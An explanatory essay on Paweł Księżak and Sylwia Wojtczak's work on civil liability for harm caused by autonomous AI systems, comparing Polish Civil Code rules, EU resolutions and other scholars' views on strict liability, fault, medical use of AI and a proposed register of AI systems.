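# Paweł Księżak on civil liability for harm caused by autonomous AI systems

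## Księżak's work on AI and the liability rules it starts from

Civil liability is the part of private law that determines who must compensate someone who suffers damage. Most of its rules developed around people who act and things that people control, and an autonomous AI system fits neither description well. It can behave in ways that its maker did not program and its user did not choose, so it may injure someone without any human having done anything wrong.

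Paweł Księżak is a Polish civil lawyer who has written for several years about civil liability for harm caused by autonomous AI systems. He is a professor at the University of Lodz, according to the staff list of its *Department of Civil Law*, and was also a judge of Poland's Supreme Court when his main book on AI came out in 2023. His other subjects include unjust enrichment, inheritance and liability for damage in general.

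### Joint and solo work

Księżak wrote most of his published work on AI and liability with Sylwia Wojtczak, a legal theorist at the same university. In *Prawa Asimova, czyli science fiction jako fundament nowego prawa cywilnego*, Księżak and Wojtczak (2020) discussed a 2017 resolution in which the European Parliament asked for civil law rules on robotics. The resolution's general principles included the laws of robotics that the novelist Isaac Asimov invented in the 1940s (a robot may not injure a human being, must obey orders, and must protect itself). Księżak and Wojtczak were not convinced that such laws could support a legal system. A joint 2021 article dealt with causation and how a court can trace damage to an AI system whose workings nobody can explain.

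The fullest statement came next, in Księżak and Wojtczak's (2023) *Toward a Conceptual Network for the Private Law of Artificial Intelligence*. The book goes through private law concept by concept, from legal subjectivity (the capacity to hold rights and duties) to contract and property, and covers liability in chapter 11. It grew out of a research project that Księżak headed. In the project's summary, the National Science Centre's *Civil law and artificial intelligence*, the applicants had already written that civil law "requires urgent, very deep changes on many levels".

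In his solo work, Księżak has turned to people who merge with machines. He began a series of articles on "cyborg law" in 2021 and developed the theme in a short book, *Artificial Intelligence and the Dawn of Cyborg Law* (Księżak, 2024). If an AI implant and the brain it serves reach a decision together, and nobody can separate their contributions, it is unclear whose fault any resulting damage is. He thinks the law will have to redefine fault for such cases. He also directs a further project, registered by the National Science Centre in 2025, which covers the civil liability of cyborgs and how fault, intent and causation should change for them.

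### Why the authors want new concepts

In their 2023 book, Księżak and Wojtczak study the common core that the legal systems of continental Europe inherited from Roman law. They leave aside national differences and the details of EU legislation, which they regard as a changeable overlay. They consider only narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, but include stronger systems than existed when they wrote. They exclude superintelligence because, they argue, nobody can predict what would happen once it arrived. They also assume that a good deal of public regulation is in place, including a compulsory register of AI systems.

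Księżak and Wojtczak's central claim about method is that lawyers cannot deal with AI through piecemeal fixes. They distinguish terms, which are labels, from concepts, which are the sets of beliefs and postulates that the labels stand for. Lawmakers facing something new can coin a term for it or stretch an old concept to cover it. Polish criminal law stretched a concept when the 1997 code extended the offence of handling stolen goods, which had covered only tangible things, to computer programs. Stretching causes confusion because people use one word for two different ideas and misunderstand each other. Księżak and Wojtczak see this confusion in the disputes over whether an AI system can be a legal person, conclude a contract or bear responsibility.

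They draw on Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who observed that textbooks written after a scientific revolution make the new science look like a continuation of the old. They argue that lawyers are even more prone to this because lawyers value stability so highly. They acknowledge that Kuhn was describing this pattern, not recommending it. The comparison explains well enough why lawyers reach for old concepts, but showing that those concepts fail would require examining the concepts themselves. Księżak is blunter in his solo book and sees little point in searching Roman law, including its rules on slaves, for guidance on machines.

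### Damage, causation and the grounds of liability

An example will help with the concepts. An electric delivery robot is driving along a pavement in Łódź with a parcel. It swerves around a pushchair, hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg. A courier company runs the robot, one of its employees watches a dozen such robots on a screen, and a separate firm built the machine. The pedestrian has no contract with any of them, so her claim is non-contractual. (If the robot had crushed the customer's parcel, the customer could have sued the company for breach of contract.)

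Księżak and Wojtczak rely for definitions on two non-binding model codes that scholars drafted by comparing European legal systems. The Draft Common Frame of Reference (DCFR) covers contracts, non-contractual damage and much else, while the Principles of European Tort Law (PETL) cover only non-contractual liability.

The first requirement for liability is damage, and not every loss qualifies. The PETL require material or immaterial harm to a legally protected interest. Life, body, dignity and liberty get the most protection, property gets extensive protection, and purely economic interests often get less. The DCFR lists recognised kinds of damage, starting with personal injury, and adds losses from the violation of other rights and interests worthy of protection where compensation would be fair and reasonable. The pedestrian's broken leg, pain and lost wages all qualify. A café that loses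 an afternoon's trade because the ambulance blocks its door has a much weaker case.

Someone's conduct must also have caused the damage. The basic test in the PETL is whether the damage would have occurred without the activity in question. Under the DCFR, a person causes damage if it results from their conduct or from a source of danger they are responsible for. The second part of this rule matters for machines because it lets a court look beyond who did what at the moment of the accident. It is no defence that an injured pedestrian had unusually brittle bones.

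The codes differ when the cause is uncertain. Suppose the robot swerved because of either a faulty sensor or an update that the courier company failed to install. Either would have been enough on its own, and nobody can tell which it was. Under the DCFR, the court presumes that each firm caused the damage unless that firm disproves it, so the pedestrian can claim the full amount from either. Under the PETL, each firm is liable in proportion to the likelihood that it was the cause. If the damage comes to 100,000 złoty and there is a 70% probability that the sensor was the cause, the manufacturer owes 70,000 and the courier company 30,000. If one firm is insolvent, the pedestrian can still claim the full amount from the other under the DCFR, but only that firm's share under the PETL.

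Besides damage and causation, liability requires a ground for making a particular person pay. Księżak and Wojtczak count at least three such grounds in civil law.

Fault liability is a duty to pay for damage that one causes intentionally or by failing to take the care the law requires. Under the PETL, that care is what a reasonable person would take in the circumstances, given factors such as the value of the interest at stake, the danger of the activity, the expertise expected of the person, the foreseeability of the damage and the cost of precautions. Normally the injured person has to prove fault, but the PETL let a court reverse the burden if the activity is dangerous enough. The authors divide fault into an outward element, the standard of care, and an inward element, the person's attitude to the act. Both are hard to apply to a robot, because nobody has settled what a reasonable robot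 would do and a machine without consciousness has no attitude to examine.

Strict liability is a duty to pay without proof of fault, usually because the liable person controls or profits from a source of risk. It still requires damage and causation. The authors mention things, dangerous activities and animals as the areas it traditionally covers. It is still the exception in most legal systems, but legislatures keep extending it, and most proposals for new technologies favour it.

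Liability for others, or vicarious liability, makes one person pay for harm caused by another, typically an employer for an employee. Under the PETL, it applies only if the helper failed to meet the required standard of conduct. If the courier company's employee ignored an alarm on the screen, the company is liable for the resulting harm. If the employee was attentive and only the robot erred, the rule does not apply unless the law treats the robot as a helper.

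### The robot under the Polish Civil Code

The exercise that follows draws partly on *Odpowiedzialność cywilna za szkody spowodowane funkcjonowaniem sztucznej inteligencji* (Kaniewski and Kowacz, 2024), which surveys how far existing Polish law can deal with AI. Księżak and Wojtczak do not carry out this exercise, and its results should not be attributed to them.

Under article 415, the general rule, whoever causes damage through their own fault must repair it. The pedestrian could sue the courier company under this rule if the company skipped maintenance or left the software unpatched. The Polish scholar M. Wałachowska, whom Kaniewski and Kowacz cite, calls this organisational fault. The pedestrian could also sue the employee or a careless developer, though the case against the developer would be harder to prove. She cannot sue the robot, which Kaniewski and Kowacz consider an object of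 the law and hardly capable of fault.

Articles 429 and 430 cover liability for the acts of others. Under article 429, a person who entrusts a task to someone else is liable for damage done in performing it, unless they show that they chose carefully or that they hired a professional. A restaurant that hired the courier company would therefore not normally be liable. Article 430 is stricter and applies to subordinates. It makes the courier company liable for its employee's fault, however carefully it chose and trained that employee. But a person must be at fault, so the pedestrian cannot recover under article 430 if only the robot went wrong.

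Article 431 makes the keeper of an animal liable even if it has strayed or escaped, unless the keeper (or someone for whom the keeper is responsible) can show absence of fault. Like an animal, a robot moves on its own in ways its keeper cannot fully foresee. Kaniewski and Kowacz call the analogy intriguing and controversial. Applying it to the pedestrian's case would shift the burden of proof to the courier company without making the company strictly liable.

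She has a stronger claim under article 435, which makes anyone who runs a business set in motion by natural forces, such as steam, gas, electricity or liquid fuel, strictly liable for damage that its operation causes. The only defenses are force majeure and the exclusive fault of the victim or of an unrelated third party. Lawyers read the article as requiring the business to use such forces directly, through machines that turn energy into work. A courier company whose deliveries depend on a fleet of electric robots seems likely to qualify, while a bakery that owns one robot and does everything else by hand does not.

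Article 436 extends the same strict liability to whoever possesses a mechanically propelled means of transport. If the courier company leases its fleet, it is liable instead of the leasing firm. It is arguable whether a knee-high machine on a pavement is a means of transport in this sense, though it does travel under its own power and carry goods. If it is, the bakery is strictly liable too.

The pedestrian's claim against the manufacturer would rest on article 449¹ and the articles that follow it, which Poland adopted to implement the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985. A producer is liable for damage caused by a dangerous product, meaning one that lacks the safety people may expect in normal use. The maker of a defective component, such as the sensor, can also be liable. Under the rules based on the 1985 directive, a product is a movable thing, though animals and electricity also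 count. The robot is therefore a product, but a navigation program that the courier company bought separately and downloaded may not be. This was among the doubts that led the European Commission to propose a new directive in 2022.

The pedestrian therefore has a strict liability claim, and doesn't have to explain why the robot swerved, if the courier company's business runs on its robots or if the robot is a means of transport. Her claim would be much weaker if a private person's software, not built into a robot or vehicle, had caused her a financial loss instead of a physical injury.

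Kaniewski and Kowacz deny that even such a case reveals a gap. They argue that civil law is meant to be complete, so where no rule fits, a court must extend the nearest one by analogy. Księżak and Wojtczak believe nearly the opposite. But analogy guarantees only that there will be some answer, and a pedestrian may still not know before she sues whether she must prove fault. Kaniewski and Kowacz themselves say that the real task is to choose between fault, risk and other grounds for liability. They also discuss A. Chłopecki's proposal to hold businesses strictly liable for their AI and private users liable only for faulty supervision, and conclude that it would need new legislation.

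### The gaps

Księżak and Wojtczak open their liability chapter with a list of seven gaps from Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner, two private law scholars who wrote in 2021 that liability law is "not at all prepared" for the dangers of algorithms. In several of these gaps, a claimant struggles to show what caused the damage or who misbehaved. This happens when connected computers cause damage together, or when nobody can tell whether the algorithm or its data went wrong. It also happens when human action and calculation are so entangled that no one can say which was responsible, as when a robot proposes a detour and an employee clicks to accept it.

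Contract law has two more gaps. A software agent may make a binding declaration that misrepresents what its principal wanted, and it is unclear whether the principal bears that risk. The agent may also perform a contract badly, yet its operator is not liable because they used it correctly and broke no duty.

The remaining two concern the grounds of liability. If all the humans involved met their obligations, fault liability provides no compensation and product liability helps only in part. Beckers and Teubner consider strict liability for industrial hazards (article 435 in Poland) a poor model because it does not fit the specific risks of digital decisions. Their objection is understandable, since a robot, unlike a boiler that bursts, may do damage while working exactly as designed, having picked what it calculated to be the least harmful of several bad options. Księżak and Wojtczak repeat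 the objection without disputing it, yet where they would make an AI system itself liable for damage, they want that liability to be mostly strict.

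## Strict liability for producers and operators

### Asimov's laws in the 2017 resolution

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) was the main early attempt to get EU liability rules for robots. The resolution, passed by 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, asked the European Commission to propose legislation. It left open whether to use strict liability or a "risk management" approach, which would hold liable whoever could reduce the risk and deal with its effects. The Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, the status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, but it insisted that responsibility must lie with a human for the time being.

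The Parliament addressed Asimov's laws to the designers, producers and operators of robots, reasoning that the laws cannot be converted into machine code. It also included a later "zeroth" law, which forbids a robot to harm humanity.

Księżak and Wojtczak ask how a civil court could apply Asimov's laws. Humanity cannot sue, so they leave the zeroth law to criminal and administrative law. They treat a robot's failure to obey orders as a matter for contract and warranty. They argue that the law against injuring human beings adds nothing to existing tort rules.

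The everyday meaning of harm is far too broad for a court to use. An AI system that wins at poker or trades well on the stock market makes its opponents poorer, and a cleaning robot may work so well that a human cleaner loses their job. None of these people can claim compensation, because the law permits the conduct that cost them money. To separate such losses from those that qualify for compensation, a court must use the existing rules on damage, which vary by country (some legal systems compensate moral harm and others do not). Damage also depends on what happened to the victim, so a loss that the law ignores when a human causes it does not become damage because a robot caused it. "Do not harm" therefore means the same as the Roman maxim *neminem laedere*, "injure no one", which tort law has always applied.

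Asimov also forbade robots to let people come to harm through inaction. Księżak and Wojtczak think the duties this would add are far too broad. Nobody can expect a robot vacuum cleaner to save a man drowning in his bath. A nursing robot would have to help every patient free of charge, although its owner bought it to earn money. They also consider it unrealistic to oblige a robot to rescue a stranger where the law does not oblige a human passer-by to do so.

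The argument is convincing, but it barely weakens the rest of the 2017 resolution, whose paragraphs on liability do not rely on Asimov.

If lawmakers insisted on turning Asimov's law into civil law, Księżak and Wojtczak would model the rule on the existing rules for unsafe products, animals and motor vehicles. The liability would have no time limit and would pass from person to person along with control of the robot. The producer or designer would be liable first, then whoever services the software and hardware, then the operator and the owner. Producer and operator might also be liable together, so that the victim could claim the full amount from either. An insurer would cover their liability, and a guarantee fund would pay if nobody else did, which would matter most for autonomous robots that have no owner. Księżak and Wojtczak presume that this liability would not depend on fault, though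 they are less sure about highly autonomous robots.

They do not explain exactly what moves liability from one person to the next. Suppose a service firm updates the delivery robot in Łódź on Monday, and on Wednesday the robot breaks the pedestrian's leg while the courier company is running it. Both firms had some control. If they are liable together, the pedestrian does not have to work out which one is responsible, but the firms still have to settle that between themselves.

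### The producer and the 1985 directive

In its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament doubted that the strict liability of producers under the 1985 Product Liability Directive was enough. A claimant had to prove the defect and its link to the damage, and robots that learn from their own experience would behave in ways nobody could foresee.

Bosek (2019), a Warsaw law professor, disagreed in *Perspektywy rozwoju odpowiedzialności cywilnej za inteligentne roboty*, arguing that the directive, as interpreted by the EU Court of Justice, gave a sufficient basis for liability for intelligent robots. Even if software alone is not a product, it is a component of the robot, so the victim need not show whether the code or the hardware failed. Anyone may reasonably expect a robot on sale not to endanger them. A producer who does not build in safeguards to stop the algorithm from developing dangerously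 should bear the risk of that development, because the risk was already known when the robot went on sale. This reasoning would make it harder for a producer to use the directive's defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. A certificate does not automatically release the producer either. To escape liability, the producer must show that the feature that caused the damage resulted from compliance with mandatory law.

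Bosek makes a good case that a court could hold the producer liable. It is less clear that many injured people would win such a judgment. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study commissioned by the European Parliament, calls for a new strict liability regime for high-risk AI, partly because the 1985 directive worked badly. It cites an evaluation for the Commission which found that only 798 cases reached the courts of 25 member states between 2001 and 2016. Claimants won at most 60% of the cases decided under the directive, and the other claims failed mainly because defects and causal links were hard to prove. In a fifth of the judgments on defective products, the courts relied on rules other than the directive.

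Producers and insurers may settle good claims before trial, so a low number of judgments does not prove that the directive failed. The difficulty of proving a defect is stronger evidence of failure, because an opaque AI system makes a defect harder to demonstrate. There may also be no defect if the robot was working as designed. The EU replaced the directive in 2024 but kept the requirement of a defect, while the operator's liability does not depend on one.

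### The 2020 Resolution

The European Parliament turned to the liability of operators in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), or the 2020 Resolution, which passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Parliament had dropped the idea of electronic persons, reasoning that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. The resolution contains a complete draft regulation, which never became law.

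The draft distinguishes two kinds of operator. A frontend operator, such as the courier company, has some control over the risk of running the system and benefits from running it. A backend operator continuously defines the features of the technology and provides data and essential support, as a firm might if it kept adjusting the robot remotely. If there are several operators, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The one who pays can then recover part of it from the others, according to how much control each had over the risk.

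Under article 4, the operator of a high-risk system is strictly liable. The operator cannot avoid liability by showing that it took due care or by arguing that the system acted autonomously, but force majeure is a defence. Under article 10, the operator is also not liable if the victim was solely to blame, and a victim who was partly to blame receives less compensation. Operators of high-risk systems must carry insurance.

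Article 5 limits compensation to €2 million for death or injury, and to €1 million for property damage or for significant immaterial harm that causes a verifiable economic loss. These limits apply to a single operation of the system, however many people it harms. If one crash injures three people whose losses are €1.5 million, €1 million and €500,000, each receives two thirds of their loss. Claims for injury expire after 30 years.

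For all other systems, article 8 presumes that the operator was at fault. The operator can rebut this presumption by proving either that the system started without the operator's knowledge, despite all reasonable precautions, or that the operator exercised due diligence. Due diligence means choosing a suitable system, putting it into operation properly, monitoring it and regularly installing all available updates. Here too, the operator cannot escape liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The operator must also pay for damage caused by a hacker's interference if the hacker cannot be traced or has no money.

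National law determines the amount of compensation for these lower-risk systems. Oddly, a person with losses of €3 million might therefore recover the full amount from the operator of an ordinary system who cannot prove due diligence, but only €2 million from the operator of a dangerous one. The limit is also hard to reconcile with the 2017 resolution, in which the Parliament opposed restricting compensation for injury merely because a machine caused it. A defender could call the limit a trade-off for not having to prove fault. Bertolini would abolish it, because €2 million may be excessive for a smart-home device and far too little for a driverless car crash with several victims.

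Much therefore depends on which systems are high-risk. Article 3 defines them as systems with a significant potential to cause harm "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". An annex was supposed to list them exhaustively, but the European Parliament left it blank. The best clue is in recital 13, which contrasts unknown people in a public square with people who have agreed to the system's use, such as surgery patients. On this test, a delivery robot on a pavement looks high-risk, but a surgical robot does not.

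### An arbitrary line

Księżak and Wojtczak object that the line between high-risk and other systems is conventional and to some degree arbitrary. They make the same objection to the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI. The proposal classified systems mainly by regulated product and area of use. Many systems fall in between, and how they are classified has severe legal consequences.

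Bertolini agrees that the AI Act's categories are not based on measured risk. Two industrial robots may do similar work and both use AI to avoid obstacles, yet the Act may require outside certification for only one. Bertolini finds this less worrying in safety rules than in liability rules. The study nevertheless proposes using the high-risk category, for consistency with the Act, and adding a procedure to confirm a system's classification before a dispute arises. But it would drop the separate regime for all other AI. The EU defines AI so broadly that even a smart toothbrush might qualify, and such a regime could gradually replace most national tort law.

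Two other Polish scholars, Świerczyński and Więckowski, argue in *Liability for damages caused by artificial intelligence systems* (2023) that the higher the risk, the stricter the liability should be. They see no need for a separate liability system for AI, since damage is the same whatever causes it. Księżak and Wojtczak make a similar point about damage when they criticise Asimov's laws, but they conclude that the law needs new concepts.

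Article 435 of the Polish Civil Code already draws a conventional line between the courier company and the bakery with a single robot, so it is not a decisive objection that a line is conventional. The two regimes in the 2020 Resolution are also more similar than the objection suggests. Even where strict liability does not apply, the operator has to disprove fault, so the outcome differs mainly when the operator can prove that it took every required step.

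### Control by the state, risk for the operator

High-risk systems would also face the most public control, with official bodies testing, registering and monitoring them. Księżak and Wojtczak consider it unjust for the state and the law to control these systems while operators bear the risk and cannot escape liability even by showing that they did everything right.

The premise that the state is in control is doubtful. A public body may approve the delivery robot, but the courier company decides where it drives, how often, and whether to run it on an icy morning. Similarly, cars need official approval and their drivers need licences, yet whoever possesses a car is strictly liable under article 436. In the 2020 Resolution, the Parliament compared the operator to the owner of a car.

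Bertolini answers the charge of injustice by arguing that strict liability need not imply blame. Its purpose is to make the party that benefits from a system and can manage its risks also bear the costs. That party can buy insurance and pass the premium on to its customers. Bertolini also thinks that safety rules and reputation do more than liability to prevent accidents, and that liability should focus on compensation. If so, licensing and strict liability serve different purposes. Even a system that has passed every test will sometimes injure someone, who will face medical bills however careful everyone was.

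Księżak and Wojtczak worry that as autonomous systems cause more of the damage, identifying everyone in the chain of liability will become harder and more expensive. They also expect the public to find it unjust when an operator who played a negligible part in an accident cannot escape liability. Partly for this reason, they want the AI system itself to be liable in some cases.

Bertolini starts from the same problem but would let the victim claim from a single operator, the last party that used the system to provide them with a product or service. In one of the study's examples, a man with an AI-controlled prosthetic arm drives off the road and dies. He may have made a mistake, the arm may have misread his nerve signals, or somebody may have maintained it badly. Making all the firms liable together would not help, because the court would first have to establish that each of them is liable.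 Under Bertolini's proposal, the operator would pay the victim and could then recover the money from whoever was really responsible. An operator that had paid out many times for the same design flaw could combine those claims and sue the manufacturer, which would be too expensive for each victim alone.

This would spare the victim from working out which firm to sue. But Bertolini goes too far in expecting it to remove the need for complex inquiries into causation. A court would still have to find out whether the AI caused the driver's death or he simply missed a bend.

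### Machines that reduce risk

Księżak and Wojtczak trace strict liability to the early industrial era, when new machines endangered people who gained nothing from them, and it seemed right that those who benefited should pay. They object that lawmakers have applied this reasoning to AI without reflection. Many new systems are meant to be more accurate and safer than what they replace, and the public benefits along with the owner. Strict liability for such systems could hold back a technology that makes people safer.

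Not all AI systems fit this description. The authors admit that non-physical damage is more complicated, and a delivery robot may add risk by putting a heavy machine where a courier used to walk. Even a system that reduces risk overall may injure someone who would have been unharmed under the old method. Their historical account also contains two reasons for strict liability, the added risk and the benefit to the user, and the benefit remains even if the added risk disappears.

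Their best example is a patient who prefers a robot to a human surgeon because the robot is more precise. They ask why the hospital should be "punished" with strict liability for using the robot when it would be liable for the surgeon only if the surgeon was at fault.

Under the 2020 Resolution this might not happen, since recital 13 suggests that surgery is not high-risk. The hospital would face only a presumption of fault. But the example is still a good test of strict liability in general. Suppose human surgeons injure 40 patients in every 10,000 and courts find negligence in five of these cases. A robot injures only 10 in 10,000, but the hospital is strictly liable for all of them. If the injuries are equally serious, the robot is four times as safe but costs the hospital twice as much in compensation. The fact that strict liability doesn't imply blame does not reduce that amount. If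 courts found negligence in 20 of the surgeons' cases, the robot would also cost the hospital less.

The problem arises because so many of the surgeons' victims receive nothing. Lawmakers could remove the unequal treatment by requiring fault in both cases or in neither. The example gives no reason to require it in both, and patients would be better off without the requirement.

Księżak and Wojtczak also imagine a delivery robot that destroys another robot waiting to receive the parcel. They see no justification for strict liability here, because both robots work under the same technical conditions and have to meet the same standards. This is persuasive, since strict liability protects outsiders from other people's machines, and here each owner exposes the other to the same kind of risk. Polish law already makes a similar exception for vehicles. Under the second paragraph of article 436, when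 two motor vehicles collide, their possessors can claim from each other only under the general rules, which means proving fault. The 2020 Resolution has no such exception. Adding one would resolve the robot case without reducing the pedestrian's protection.

### Strict liability in most cases

Despite these objections, Księżak and Wojtczak want an AI system's own liability to be strict "in most of the cases". They also concede that strict liability for producers, operators and other holders of AI seems to protect vulnerable people better, is easier to apply and appears sufficient for today's needs.

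For now, they can consistently accept strict liability as a simple rule and warn that it will fit less well as AI systems become safer and more autonomous.

The future they describe is harder to reconcile with their objections. If the AI system pays, the operator no longer bears the risk of something the state controls, at least on paper. But a surgical robot that is liable without fault is still treated more harshly than a human surgeon, and the hospital will probably pay for the robot's insurance. The authors also believe that much of today's technology reduces physical risk. If that is a reason to require fault, it applies to a large share of AI systems, and strict liability would no longer be the usual rule.

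They could limit the exception to systems that have been shown to reduce risk. Somebody would then have to decide how large the reduction must be and what to compare the system with. The resulting line would be as much a matter of convention as the one they reject between high-risk systems and other systems.

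## Fault of the person who uses an AI, and of the AI itself

Where liability is not strict, an injured person has to show that somebody fell below the standard of care. Księżak and Wojtczak believe that AI will raise this standard, in some fields beyond what an unaided human can meet. Most of their examples come from medicine.

### Refusing to use an AI

Księżak considers a hospital that cannot afford a diagnostic system to be in much the same position as one that cannot afford an expensive drug, and legal systems already differ over how to treat the latter. But once a system is legal, affordable and better than a human, a doctor who refuses to use it, or discourages the patient from using it, makes a culpable error if the patient suffers as a result. Księżak is more cautious about other fields, saying only that not using an AI "may become the basis of attributing fault".

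They expect certification to bring this about quickly. Because people distrust machines, regulators will probably approve only systems that clearly outperform the best professionals. Each approval will then be official evidence that human professionals do the job worse. If software reads X-rays far better than a radiologist and costs little, hospitals will have to switch to it at once.

Better tools have always raised the standard of care, but Księżak and Wojtczak think AI differs because it takes over the decision. A lumberjack with an electric saw still chooses which tree to cut down, whereas an AI system will choose the tree. A person who disregards the system therefore takes a legal risk. The European Parliament recognised this danger in a 2019 resolution on industrial policy, asking that fear of a lawsuit not drive doctors to accept a machine's diagnosis against their own judgment. Księżak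 and Wojtczak call such protection rather utopian and doubt that anyone would want treatment from a doctor whom the law allows to offer less than the best available.

Hacker and colleagues (2020), who looked mainly at German and American law, agree that a doctor may one day be negligent for not using an AI, but they set conditions. The model must consistently outperform humans, both in independent studies and in real clinics. Its cost must be reasonable for the practice, though a practice that cannot afford it must refer the patient to one that can. It must also fit into the clinic's routine, which normally means that doctors can see the reasons for its output. This last condition would slow the change that Księżak and Wojtczak predict, because doctors might be free to use an opaque model but would rarely have a duty to. Hacker and colleagues allow an exception for a nearly perfect model,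 provided the clinic has a way to handle disagreements, such as a panel of specialists.

### Following the AI

The authors also argue that correct use of a certified AI excuses the user. The user must choose the system carefully, check its source and registration, follow the manufacturer's instructions, install updates and have the system tested when the law requires it. If the user has done this, a court has no reason to look for fault just because they didn't check a particular decision.

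Księżak and Wojtczak compare the user's liability, in a single sentence, to liability for an animal. They presumably mean that a dog's keeper must look after it properly but does not approve everything it does. The comparison does not help them much, because under article 431 keepers must show that they were not at fault, and a keeper who watches the dog attack a child without calling it off can hardly do so. Księżak and Wojtczak want to drop this duty to supervise at the moment of danger, which the 2020 Resolution kept by making monitoring part of due diligence.

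Księżak and Wojtczak consider such monitoring irrational. If a certified AI makes fewer mistakes than the doctor, then whenever the two disagree the doctor is more likely to be wrong. They accept that the law will go on requiring human oversight for psychological and social reasons, but they expect it to become a "meaningless ritual" in which a person merely confirms that the staff followed the operating procedure. They argue that the real check should take place before the system reaches the market. They also worry that people might overrule an AI for bad motives. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required that people be able to override or stop a high-risk system, and they imagine a mayor who cancels an AI's volcano warning for fear of losing tourists.

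Hacker and colleagues take the opposite view of oversight. They argue that a doctor with good professional grounds for thinking the model wrong must override it, and must not be liable for doing so even if the model turns out to have been right, because negligence depends on whether the doctor acted carefully, not on the outcome. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation is liable only if the reasons for departing from it were obvious enough to a professional. They add that machines and people tend to make different mistakes, so the two together probably do better than either alone.

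Suppose an AI and a doctor each make the same 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses. The AI gets 2% wrong and the doctor 10%, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong in 2 cases, the AI alone in 18 and the doctor alone in 98. They therefore disagree in 116 cases, and the AI is right in 98 of them. Always following the AI produces 20 errors, and always following the doctor produces 100. A doctor who overrode the AI only in the 18 cases where it alone was wrong would reduce the total to 2. Nobody can identify those cases perfectly, but imperfect selection can still help. If the doctor overrides the AI 20 times and is right in 12, the total falls from 20 to 16. Assuming that all errors are equally serious, overriding reduces errors as long as the doctor is right in more than half of the overrides.

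The dispute therefore depends on whether doctors can recognise enough of the 18. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. Thirteen ear doctors in Seoul diagnosed 100 images, first alone and three months later with an AI's suggestions. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They still rejected the AI's suggestion in 104 of these, and were right in only 33 of those 104. The AI alone was right on 95% of the images. The three groups of doctors who could see its answers scored between 86.6% and 93.8%, so each group would have done better by copying it. The professors rejected its suggestions most readily and scored lower than the senior residents, although they had scored much higher than them without the AI.

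This is good evidence against overriding an AI on a hunch, but weaker evidence against the rule that Hacker and colleagues propose, since the doctors saw only still images, had a minute for each and received no reasons for the AI's answers. Doctors did much better in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), which concerned children with a rare disease that makes bones brittle. Five or more radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 findings and were right about 76 of them. Hacker and colleagues say a doctor may have good reason to override the AI when, for example, a case is unusual and the training data probably lacked others like it. But a doctor working alone doesn't have four colleagues to confirm a suspicion, which is an argument for their panel.

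In some fields the AI is not better than the person checking it. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) found that AI services were right about bleeding in the brain in 90.1% of cases, while radiologists who could see the AI's results were right in 99.5%. Księżak and Wojtczak's argument would not apply to those services, because it assumes that the machine has been certified to outperform humans.

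Even where the AI is better than the doctor, the rule of Hacker and colleagues seems preferable. It protects doctors who override the AI only if they have professional grounds, so it gives little protection to a doctor who is merely stubborn. Księżak and Wojtczak's rule, taken literally, would excuse a doctor who acted on a report that plainly described another patient's lungs. They could make an exception for glaring errors, but the doctor would then have to read the report, which would restore some oversight.

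Their third question is whether humans and AI can work side by side under different standards. They think the answer depends on the field. In medicine there may be a single standard that only machines can reach, and human doctors will have to withdraw from the areas where it applies, if only to avoid liability. This standard is less harsh than it sounds, since a doctor can meet it by using the machine. On the roads, two standards may coexist for a time. A court would expect more care from an autonomous car than from a human driver, and might judge the same accident differently depending on which was driving. The authors expect insurance premiums to discourage human driving until the law eventually bans it.

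### Fault without a mind

Księżak and Wojtczak would give some AI systems legal subjectivity limited to the function each system performs. Such an AI could own property and pay for the damage it causes. Because they also doubt that strict liability will always be fair, they need a way to decide whether an AI was at fault. They call this fault "culpability", which includes both intention and negligence.

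Most lawyers would object that fault requires a state of mind and that an AI has none. The authors reply that courts do not really examine minds, because if they did, they would welcome brain scans instead of being wary of them. They follow the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, who wrote that responsibility is a contract between people and that no area of the brain contains it. They also quote Jerry Kaplan, a writer on AI, who argues that a psychopath who does not feel that murder is wrong can still be responsible for it if he knows that society regards it as wrong. Kaplan thinks a programmer could give a machine that knowledge.

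Their main analogy is with companies. A board of three directors votes on a proposal to strengthen a building, which needs an absolute majority to pass. One director votes for, one votes against and one abstains, so the proposal fails. The building collapses, and a court finds the company at fault, although only one director opposed the work. The fault, they argue, came from the votes together with the voting rule, which is a social fact. They describe companies, humans and AI systems as "physical-social systems" and suggest, though they admit they are not certain, that any such system may be culpable.

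The example shows that a company's fault is more than the sum of its directors' intentions, but not that there can be fault where nobody has a mind, because each of the three directors could have understood that the building was weak. The DCFR definitions cited for this view support it only in part. They define negligence as a failure to take proper care, which can be assessed from the outside, but intention as wanting to cause the damage, or acting deliberately in the knowledge that it will almost certainly follow. The claim that an AI can be negligent is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that it can act with intent.

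### The register and the two presumptions

Księżak and Wojtczak's test for fault depends on their proposed compulsory register of AI systems. They would prefer a global register but think an EU one more likely. The Commission's 2021 proposal required registration only for certain high-risk systems. Księżak and Wojtczak would register every AI, because systems that are harmless individually may be dangerous together. Unregistered AI would be illegal. Each entry would state the system's function and its expected effectiveness, since some systems, such as those that forecast the weather, cannot always be right. People could rely on the entry as they rely on a land register. The AI would identify itself to others with a symbol they could use to look up its powers and the person liable for it. It would gain legal capacity on registration and only within the registered scope, so a contract outside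 that scope would be void.

The register supports two rebuttable presumptions, which a court accepts until someone disproves them. The first is that the AI performs only its declared function. A claimant can rebut this if the AI's author confirms that the system was doing something else, if someone hacked the system, or if the circumstances make a different function highly probable. The AI then counts as having acted with intent. The second presumption is that the AI performs its function as effectively as declared. If it performs the function badly, it counts as negligent, unless the injured person caused the poor performance or it resulted from circumstances that neither the AI nor its author could influence, such as data that allowed no better result.

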